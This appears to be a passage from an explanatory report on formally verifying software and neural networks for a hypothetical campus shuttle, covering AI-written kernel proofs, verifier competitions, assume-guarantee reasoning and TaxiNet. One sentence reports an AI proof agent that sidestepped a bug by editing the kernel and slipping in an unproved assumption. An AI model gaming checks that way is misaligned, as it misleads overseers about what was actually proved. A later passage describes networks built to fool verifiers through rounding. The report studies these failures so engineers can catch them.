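If both researchers worked full-time for the 102 days, they spent about seven person-months, roughly a thirty-fifth of the effort seL4 took. Part of the saving comes from tools that did not exist in 2009, such as Iris. At this rate, 100,000 lines of shuttle software would take about eight person-years, which a company could afford. The proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times as many as seL4's, but nobody needs to read them because the proof assistant checks them.

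### The work that remains

People still had to decide what to prove about xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to the agents were about three times the length of their own long paper. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at inventing abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents reasoned about individual bytes on the disk and got stuck until the researchers made them introduce the concepts of file and directory. On several tasks, the agents kept producing theorems without making progress, and the researchers had to discard days of work and start again with a more precise goal.

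One agent, unaware of a bug, got around it by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption. A proof assistant accepts such an assumption as a premise, so engineers have to check which assumptions the final theorem depends on. Kan and colleagues automatically rejected any edit that added an assumption or left a proof unfinished.

The specification is easy to produce when a trusted original exists. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes AI models that translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved that the translations were equivalent. The models completed 97% on their own, and staff spent about two person-days on the six hardest. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years for the verification alone. Its software generated the specifications automatically, because each translation only had to match its original. The shuttle's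 engineers have no original to match, so they still have to identify requirements themselves, such as not blocking a fire station.

Faults can also remain in the unverified code around a proof. AI agents proved a file-compression library called lean-zip correct, and *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent searching for bugs wouldn't assume the code was correct and give up. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that the agent found two bugs in 105 million test runs, both outside the verified code. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports that an AI-written interpreter, which has a proved core and handles 47 kinds of instruction, didn't crash on any of 98.2 million automatically generated inputs.

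The model of the physical world is the hardest part to replace. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official formal description of RISC-V processors and added their own models of memory and devices. They compared the combined model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and also found a bug in the official description. The shuttle's engineers have no official description of tyres, wet leaves or students. An AI agent could help them write one, but a proof assistant can't check whether it matches real conditions on the street.

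### The guaranteed safe AI debate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much wider use of such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For the shuttle, the guarantee might be that the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below one in 2 million per encounter, the limit its engineers derived earlier.

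In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. For example, proving that a DNA-synthesis machine can never make anything harmful would require modeling what its products do inside a human body. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models in time to help. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic made a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

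Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argued in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model. The model needs to cover only what matters for safety, and it can use cautious estimates where knowledge is missing. AI systems could also help people write the models and specifications.

The xv6 proof supports the proposal's optimism about the cost of verification, but it doesn't address Dickson's main objection, because a processor is a human design with a published specification.

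Cautious estimates work for some parts of the shuttle's world model. For example, the engineers can assume braking at only 3 m/s² and accept longer stopping distances. Pedestrians are more difficult. At 10 m/s on a dry road, the shuttle takes 2.5 s to stop. Somebody walking at 1.5 m/s covers less than 4 m in that time, but a sprinter at 10 m/s covers 25 m. To guarantee that it is stationary before anyone can reach its path, the shuttle would have to stop whenever a person was within 25 m of that path, and on a busy campus it would hardly move. If the engineers assume that everybody walks, the shuttle can operate normally, but the guarantee no longer covers anyone who runs.

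A probabilistic model is a compromise, but the engineers would need data on how often people run into the road. They would also have to include how often the neural network that detects people misses someone.

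## Verifying neural networks

The shuttle's braking proof assumes that its detector reports every pedestrian, and the engineers need evidence for that assumption. The detector's code is a short program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers. What it recognises depends on its weights, say 25 million numbers set during training.

A reviewer could read a neural network's code in a day and confirm that it does the arithmetic correctly. But this would not show what the network does, because the same code with different weights would do a different task, such as recognising mushrooms. Reading the weights does not help either, because a weight of 0.037 means nothing apart from the millions of others.

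Structural coverage of the code is just as uninformative. Processing one photograph of an empty road runs almost every line of the program, so the engineers would reach almost full coverage before showing the detector a pedestrian. Counting the network's activated units is little better, because tests that activate more units don't necessarily find more faults, according to research that Zheng and colleagues cite.

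The engineers can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians at 30 m" to the file of weights but not to any part of it, so if the detector fails the requirement, they can't tell which weights to inspect. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and machine learning as a compromise, because rules are usually easier to verify but learning scales better. The shuttle's engineers have no workable set of rules for finding people in images.

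### Robustness as a property to prove

A verification tool needs a property that refers only to the network's inputs and outputs. The usual one is local robustness. The engineers choose an image x, a distance ε and a safe set S of outputs, such as all those that report a pedestrian. They then try to prove that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the output N(x′) is in S.

N is the network, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any number in the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is one level, each of the six million numbers in the shuttle's image can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. There are then up to 3^6,000,000 possible images, which is too many to test one at a time.

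### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a toy detector with a single input, x, which is the change in an image's overall brightness. The engineers allow anything from −1 (darker) to 1 (brighter). Two ReLUs feed the output, a pedestrian score s:

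h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

s = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The detector reports a pedestrian if s is above 0. To verify that it always reports one, a tool looks for a counterexample, meaning a value of x between −1 and 1 that satisfies these equations and makes s zero or less. If no such value exists, the detector reports a pedestrian for every x in that range.

The tool first bounds each unit. Both h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because it allows the image to be much brighter and much darker at the same time.

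So the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so s = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so s = 1.5 + x, which is again at least 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two linear bounds add up to 1, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and s is at least 0.5. The x cancels out because the linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on x, which the separate ranges do not. The leading tools compute linear bounds like these on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose.

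### Why some networks take exponentially long

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, activation patterns. Within one pattern, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to finish. As with state explosion in the planner, a good tool has to avoid checking most of the cases.

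No tool is likely to manage this for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Their proof builds logic out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or". Adding up n such results and requiring the total to be n computes "and". A network can therefore represent any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of three-way "or" conditions. A tool that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

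This limit is milder than undecidability, because a tool can in principle always get an answer by working through all the patterns. The worst case also may not be typical. Katz and colleagues found that their tool, Reluplex, often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before the tighter bounds settled all the others.

### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

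The team checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. Two properties forbid the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on 42 networks, averaging 11 minutes per network for one property and 5 for the other. A third property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks in 110 hours total and ran out of time on four. It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already suggested.

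Later tools are far faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu property and a network. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per pair, proving the property for 139 and finding a counterexample for 47.

These properties all concern a single piece of advice, but an aircraft receives new advice every second, and a series of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the next advice. The analysis assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

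They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the networks on every relevant grid point instead of reasoning about individual ReLUs. They started from near mid-air collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. If they reached a point where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, about 60,760 feet apart, they had found a complete route to a near mid-air collision.

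The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same way. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back in. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe only under restrictions, such as keeping the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

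Simulation would have found some of these failures but could easily have missed others. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when vertical separation was constant. When vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition is the best evidence of what the tools can do. In the main track of the July 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers) to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Almost a third of the problems concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Excluding these, α,β-CROWN settled 91%.

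Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Network | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
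| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Factors other than size also make networks hard to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but they combine their inputs in more complicated ways than a ReLU network does, and the winner left more than a third of those problems unsolved. The properties being verified also differ, since some VGG-16 problems involve changes to every value in the image and others to only a single pixel.

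The traffic-sign results matter more to an assessor. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool showed that 36 were false by finding, for each one, a small change to the image that altered the network's answer.

The competition's closest match to the shuttle's detector is a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO. The property to verify is that at least one of its boxes still marks the same object after any small change to the image. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 images. But these images are only 52 pixels square, and a two-megapixel camera image has about 740 times as many pixels.

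### Errors in the tools and in the arithmetic

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Agate, a newcomer, made 955 such errors, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94, and the winner made one.

A false proof is the most dangerous kind of error, and it is hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, chosen to escape the quick searches that tools run first. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of such problems, all with counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably meant that the tool had a bug. The winner's only error in 2026 came on that year's version of the benchmark.

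The vision transformer problems lack this protection. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of them, 77 more than the winner. But the people who set the problems had filtered out nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT may simply have a better method, but it made ten errors on other benchmarks.

AI has made verifiers easier to write, as it has with proofs about ordinary code. Two people used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors. An assessor still has to decide whether to trust its answers. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

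Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs in the vehicle. Many verification tools assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 from the sum gives 0. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1, and a graphics processor may perform the operations in either order.

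Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they could not guarantee the results of their verifier, Reluplex, because they used rounded arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs on which rounding made two verifiers' conclusions false. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

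Those networks were deliberately designed to mislead, so this mainly matters if the shuttle's maker buys its detector from a supplier it doesn't trust. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mostly when the score is very close to the threshold, and engineers can require a safety margin around the threshold.

### What a faster verifier would not fix

Even if a future tool could settle any robustness question about the shuttle's detector in a second, the engineers would still not know how often the detector misses people.

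Robustness only requires the detector to give the same answer for an image and every slightly altered version of it, so if it overlooks a man in a grey coat in all of them, it is still robust there. Engineers can rule this out by defining the safe set as "reports a pedestrian", but only for images that somebody has already labelled. Proving the property around 10,000 photographs of pedestrians would not cover the next person to cross the road, because her image will not be within ε of any of them.

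For ACAS Xu, a single property can cover every aircraft beyond a certain distance, because distance is one of the network's inputs. The shuttle's network has six million inputs, but none of them indicates whether a pedestrian is present. The engineers therefore face the same specification problem they had when writing the braking requirement, and more computing power can't solve it.

A small change on the street can change pixel values by far more than ε. Suppose a pedestrian at 30 m takes up 4,000 pixels. If she swaps a black coat for a white one, thousands of pixel values change by around 200 levels, whereas the competition's image problems typically allow changes of 1 to 15. Rain blurs edges and adds reflections all over the image. A human driver would barely notice some of these changes, but all of them take the image far outside the region that the proof covers.

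Raising ε to cover such changes would make the property false for most detectors, and training a network to satisfy it reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for state-of-the-art networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With changes of up to 2 levels, the more provably robust of two networks classified 84% of unaltered images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. With changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding network was provably robust on 35% of images and classified 57% of unaltered images correctly, too few for a pedestrian detector.

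Researchers have tried to define more realistic changes. In the competition, the indoor object classifiers must withstand camera movement rather than arbitrary changes to pixels, and the winner settled 99 of those 100 problems. But the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the shuttle travels a metre between images, about 100,000 times as far.

Other benchmarks put an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the network under test. In one, the generator draws the view of a car at a given distance, with four further numbers controlling the surroundings, and the tool must prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly. The two leading tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. This is an advance because the property now covers changes in the scene. However, the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so the engineers would have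 to show that it can draw everyone who might cross the campus. They face the same difficulty with a simulator.

### Vision-language-action models

Developers of robots and vehicles have begun to use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and output the machine's next movements. These models often have billions of parameters. One with 5 billion would be about 36 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition. The winner of that competition struggled even with vision transformers of fewer than 80,000 parameters.

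Some researchers are trying to extend direct proof to such models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on verifying large GPT models, which would address the language part. But Zheng and colleagues argue that proving a whole model correct is the wrong goal. Their reasons are that these models are large, partly random and open-ended, and that safety depends on how they interact with the rest of the system.

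Zheng and colleagues propose surrounding the model with parts that engineers can verify. The model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, listing each object with its position, how uncertain the model is and how long the information remains valid. In conditions it was not designed for, the model would have to report "unknown". Engineers could then verify the rules for reasoning about this description and the limits on what the vehicle may do. As a working example, Zheng and colleagues cite behaviour trees (charts of a robot's decisions) that contain neural networks at marked points. Researchers have verified some of these trees against requirements in temporal logic.

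In this design, the model describes the scene, and verified rules act on that description. The model no longer controls the vehicle directly, which gives up much of the appeal of vision-language-action models. The original problem also remains, because the rules depend on the description being accurate. If the model omits a pedestrian, the rules will treat the road as clear even when they work exactly as verified.

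### Statistical guarantees instead of proof

Since proof can't establish that the detector finds pedestrians, some researchers would accept a guaranteed error rate instead. Conformal prediction is a popular way to get one. It treats the network as a black box, so it works for a model of any size, and it uses real images, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Suppose the engineers record 999 encounters in which a pedestrian was visible from 30 m away. For each one, they note the pedestrian's distance when the detector first reported them, or 0 m if it never did. The tenth-shortest distance is 18 m. If the next encounter is like the others, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the ten shortest is at most 1%. The engineers can therefore claim at least a 99% chance that the detector will report the next pedestrian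 at 18 m or more, which exceeds the 15 m the shuttle needs to stop.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include methods of this kind. NNV's developers say their method scales better to larger networks and inputs. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such bounds in the requirements for a perception component.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the recorded encounters and the future one could have occurred in any order with equal probability. In practice, future data must come from the same source as the data already collected. A verification tool can ensure this by drawing random samples from a range the engineers have defined, but nobody can ensure it on a campus. If the engineers record encounters in July and launch the shuttle in September, it will encounter crowds of new students, lower sun and the first wet leaves. The 99% guarantee may no longer hold,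 and the July data would not reveal the error.

The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, the detector could miss every wheelchair user and still satisfy the 99% claim.

A 1% failure rate is also far too high for the shuttle, which may mishandle at most one encounter in 2 million. To guarantee that rate by the same method, the engineers would need about 2 million recorded encounters, and the detector would have to report the pedestrian in time in every one. At one encounter every 10 hours, collecting them would take 20 million hours of driving, or 23 years with 100 shuttles. The engineers could speed this up by paying people to step in front of the shuttle, but people who know it is coming don't behave like students looking at their phones, so the recorded encounters would no longer come from the same source as the real ones.

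## Combining component results into a claim about the whole system

The shuttle's engineers now have a proof of the braking code and statistical evidence about the detector. Suppose they have also tested the brakes on a track. Each result covers one part of what happens between a student stepping off the kerb and the shuttle stopping. Testing the complete vehicle would take 30 million hours, and nobody can yet write a single proof that covers everything, so the engineers have to build a claim about the whole shuttle from results about its parts.

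### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The standard way to combine component results is assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineers split the shuttle into two parts. M₁ is the planner, the controller and the brakes, and M₂ is the camera and the detector. The property they want, P, is that the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian. M₁ can't guarantee P alone, because the shuttle would hit anyone the detector missed. So they prove P under an assumption, A, that the detector reports every pedestrian in the path while the person is still more than 15 m away.

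The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" means there is no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two parts running together. In words, if the shuttle stops in time whenever the detector reports in time, and the detector always reports in time, then the shuttle always stops in time.

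Checking each component separately is the usual answer to state explosion because it avoids exploring the joint states of the whole system. Suppose a system has ten processes with 1,000 states each, and engineers check each process separately, using a ten-state assumption in place of the other nine. Each check covers at most 10,000 joint states, so all ten cover at most 100,000 instead of 10³⁰. This reduction depends on finding assumptions that are small but still strong enough for the proof.

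The method also suits products built from other companies' parts. Burgio and colleagues point out that competing suppliers may not disclose how their components work. With a documented contract, an engineer can check how a component fits into the vehicle without knowing its internal design. But they warn that the assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice.

When a system has more than two components, the engineers have to check two conditions. The components' guarantees must together imply the system requirement, and each component's assumptions must follow from the other components' guarantees and the engineers' assumptions about the environment. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) states both conditions formally.

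### A wet road

For the shuttle, the contracts might be:

- Detector: in daylight, it reports every pedestrian in the path while they are more than 15 m away.
- Planner, controller and brakes: on a dry road, at up to 10 m/s, they stop the shuttle within 15 m of receiving a report.

If nobody steps out closer than that, the two guarantees combine into the property the engineers want.

In rain, the brakes slow the shuttle at only 3 m/s², so it needs 21.7 m to stop. It would hit a pedestrian 15 m away at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h. An investigator who tested every component after the crash would find that each one met its contract, because the detector reported the pedestrian in time and the guarantee about stopping applied only to dry roads.

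Checking the second condition would have exposed this gap. The shuttle's operating domain excludes snow and ice but not rain, so nothing in the specification implies a dry road. The engineers could require the detector to report people at 21.7 m, but rain also blurs its images. Or they could limit the shuttle to 8.1 m/s on wet roads so that it still stops within 15 m. Some component would then have to guarantee that it recognises a wet road, and it would need its own contract.

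The check works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the brake supplier reports that the vehicle stops within 15 m but doesn't mention that the track was dry, the contracts will appear compatible even if the vehicle has to brake on wet roads.

### Alice at the intersection

Unwritten assumptions put a team led by Caltech out of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Its entry, a converted van called Alice, ran 48 programs on 25 processors. The team tested each component against "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others, as Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) recall in *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*. Three functions turned out to matter:

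- The path planner generated a series of points for the van to follow.
- Obstacle avoidance braked hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.
- The steering interface limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering hardware.

Alice completed two rounds without trouble. The third required sharp left turns while merging into traffic. At low speed, the van couldn't turn its wheels fast enough to follow the planned path, so it strayed. The obstacle avoidance software then braked, and the planner generated a new path with an even sharper turn, which the van was even less able to follow. As the cycle repeated, Alice stuttered in the middle of a busy intersection and nearly crashed. The organisers disqualified it.

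All three functions worked as their designers intended. The fault appeared only when the van was moving slowly and had to follow a sharply turning path. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving had not revealed it. The driving was weak evidence because, by the zero-failure formula, 300 fault-free miles can rule out with 95% confidence only faults that occur more than about once per 100 miles.

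The team later worked out the missing contract in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, 2012). They modelled the van and its controller without specifying what the planner would do. They then derived geometric conditions on the planned path and proved that if a path meets them, the van stays within a fixed distance of it. With such a contract, the planner's testers would have had a concrete requirement to check.

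However, they wrote this proof after diagnosing the problem. A contract based on a model without the steering limit might have allowed paths with turns that were too sharp. Mitra and colleagues recommend that designers describe everything a component's surroundings might do, including unexpected behaviour. That would have covered the sharp turns, but somebody would still have had to remember the limit in the steering interface.

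### Multiplying failure probabilities

The contracts so far have been all or nothing, but the shuttle's detector sometimes misses people. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all 15 images taken before the person is too close is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. That would be 500 million times lower than the shuttle's limit of one mishandled encounter in 2 million.

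Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, low sun shines from behind the pedestrian and blinds the detector, so that it fails on all 15 images together. The probability of missing the person is then 10⁻⁴. At the start of term, when somebody steps out about once an hour, that is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or 1,000 times the target. Even in the holidays, with one encounter every 10 hours, the rate is 100 times the target.

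The blinding raises the share of images in which the detector misses a pedestrian from 10% to just 10.01%, so an assessor who saw only this average could not tell the blinded detector from the original.

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the shuttle also has a lidar that misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If its failures are independent of the camera's, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. If fog blinds both in one encounter in 100,000, the joint rate is at least 1,000 times higher. An engineer who knows only the two separate rates can conclude only that the joint rate is between zero and one in 10,000.

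### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tried to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail in one run in a million. The system fails if at least two are wrong in the same run. With p as the failure probability of one version, independence gives

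3p² − 2p³,

or about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run a second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 180 inputs. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other experiments confirmed their conclusion, although researchers have debated how credible such experiments are.

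Software versions written separately can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two suppliers' detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If all pedestrians are equally hard to detect, both detectors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose a tenth of pedestrians wear dark clothes, and each detector misses 10% of them and nobody else. Each detector still misses 1% of pedestrians overall, but both miss the same person once in 1,000 encounters.

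Knight and Leveson's programs were far less reliable than life-critical software, so their experiment doesn't prove that highly reliable versions would also fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could settle this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test still has a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure. The testers would be tempted to conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then claim a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

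To rule this out, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly. That takes as long as testing the whole system, which the independence assumption was supposed to make unnecessary. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the shuttle's target, the measurement would again take 30 million hours. Experiments can therefore disprove that versions fail independently, but can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter here.

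### TaxiNet: deriving what the network must do

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. It takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The system is unsafe if the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35° away from it.

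Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the assume-guarantee rule to this system. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement, and first confirmed that the system was safe if the network made no errors. They then allowed the network to output anything, and used a tool to compute which sequences of outputs would keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption about the network, meaning that it rules out only sequences that could make the aircraft unsafe.

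The assumption was much smaller than the model it came from. In the coarsest version, the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. In the finest, the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the tool took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers also turned the assumptions into requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and pointing more than about 12° further right, three of the network's nine possible outputs in the coarsest model are acceptable. All three make the controller turn left, so the network may misjudge the position or the angle as long as the error doesn't change the command. An industrial partner was using these requirements to help specify the network.

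This establishes the rule's first premise, that the aircraft is safe if the network satisfies the assumption. The second premise is that the network does satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Current neural network verifiers don't provide one either, since they prove properties only for inputs close to chosen images.

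### TaxiNet: measuring the network instead

Another way to complete the argument is to measure how often the network is wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities calculated from 11,108 images. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified its heading as straight in 67.5% of images, left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%. The table's size depends on the number of possible outputs, so a network with a billion parameters would need no larger a table than a small network with the same possible outputs.

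The table also suggests that an attempt to prove the second premise would fail. When the aircraft pointed right, the network reported left in 10.7% of images. None of the three acceptable outputs in the example above includes this error. Unless the network does much better when the aircraft is far to the right, it regularly violates the requirement.

With the table, a probabilistic model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. Accounting for the table's statistical uncertainty was much harder, and the researchers could calculate confidence intervals for only four steps within their two-hour limit.

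The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change over time. At each step, the model draws a new error from the table, regardless of earlier errors. This has the same weakness as multiplying the shuttle detector's 15 miss rates. If darkness causes an error in one image, it will probably cause one in the next.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of lighting by dividing the images into bright and dark ones and making a table for each. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They calculated the probability of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight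 ahead.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3% |
| Bright | Dark | 32% |
| Dark | Bright | 37% |
| Dark | Dark | 55% |
| Mixed at random | Mixed at random | 31% |

In the last row, the model chooses the lighting again at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. An assessor who relied on this figure would greatly underestimate the danger at night and overestimate it tenfold on a bright day. The results come from an experimental network in a simplified model, so the percentages are weak evidence about real aircraft. But the same pattern should appear whenever an average hides a shared cause.

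Watson and colleagues also found that the order of events mattered. In a second study, of a simulated race car, the probability of an error was 34% for four left turns in a row, 7% for four right turns and zero for four straights, but 51% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn. The car did worse on this sequence than on four left turns, probably because the straights left it in a bad position for the final turn. A single error probability for left turns could not have predicted the result for the mixed sequence.

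Watson and colleagues combine stretches correctly by keeping track of where the vehicle is likely to be at the end of each one. They prepared these summaries once for TaxiNet, in about 80 seconds, and could then combine them in any order with almost no further computation. A standard tool took 482 seconds to handle 64 bright stretches as one large model.

They also give a rule for sequences whose order nobody knows in advance. If some condition on the vehicle's likely position holds before every stretch and still holds after it, and each stretch then has an error probability of at most ε, the probability of an error in k stretches is at most

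1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε at 1%, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%. The stretches may come in any order, and the engineers don't have to assume that errors within a stretch are independent of the lighting.

The shuttle's engineers could likewise measure the detector separately in each condition they list, such as rain or shade. This would reveal the blinding in low sun that the average concealed, but only if their list included low sun.

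### How much tools can automate

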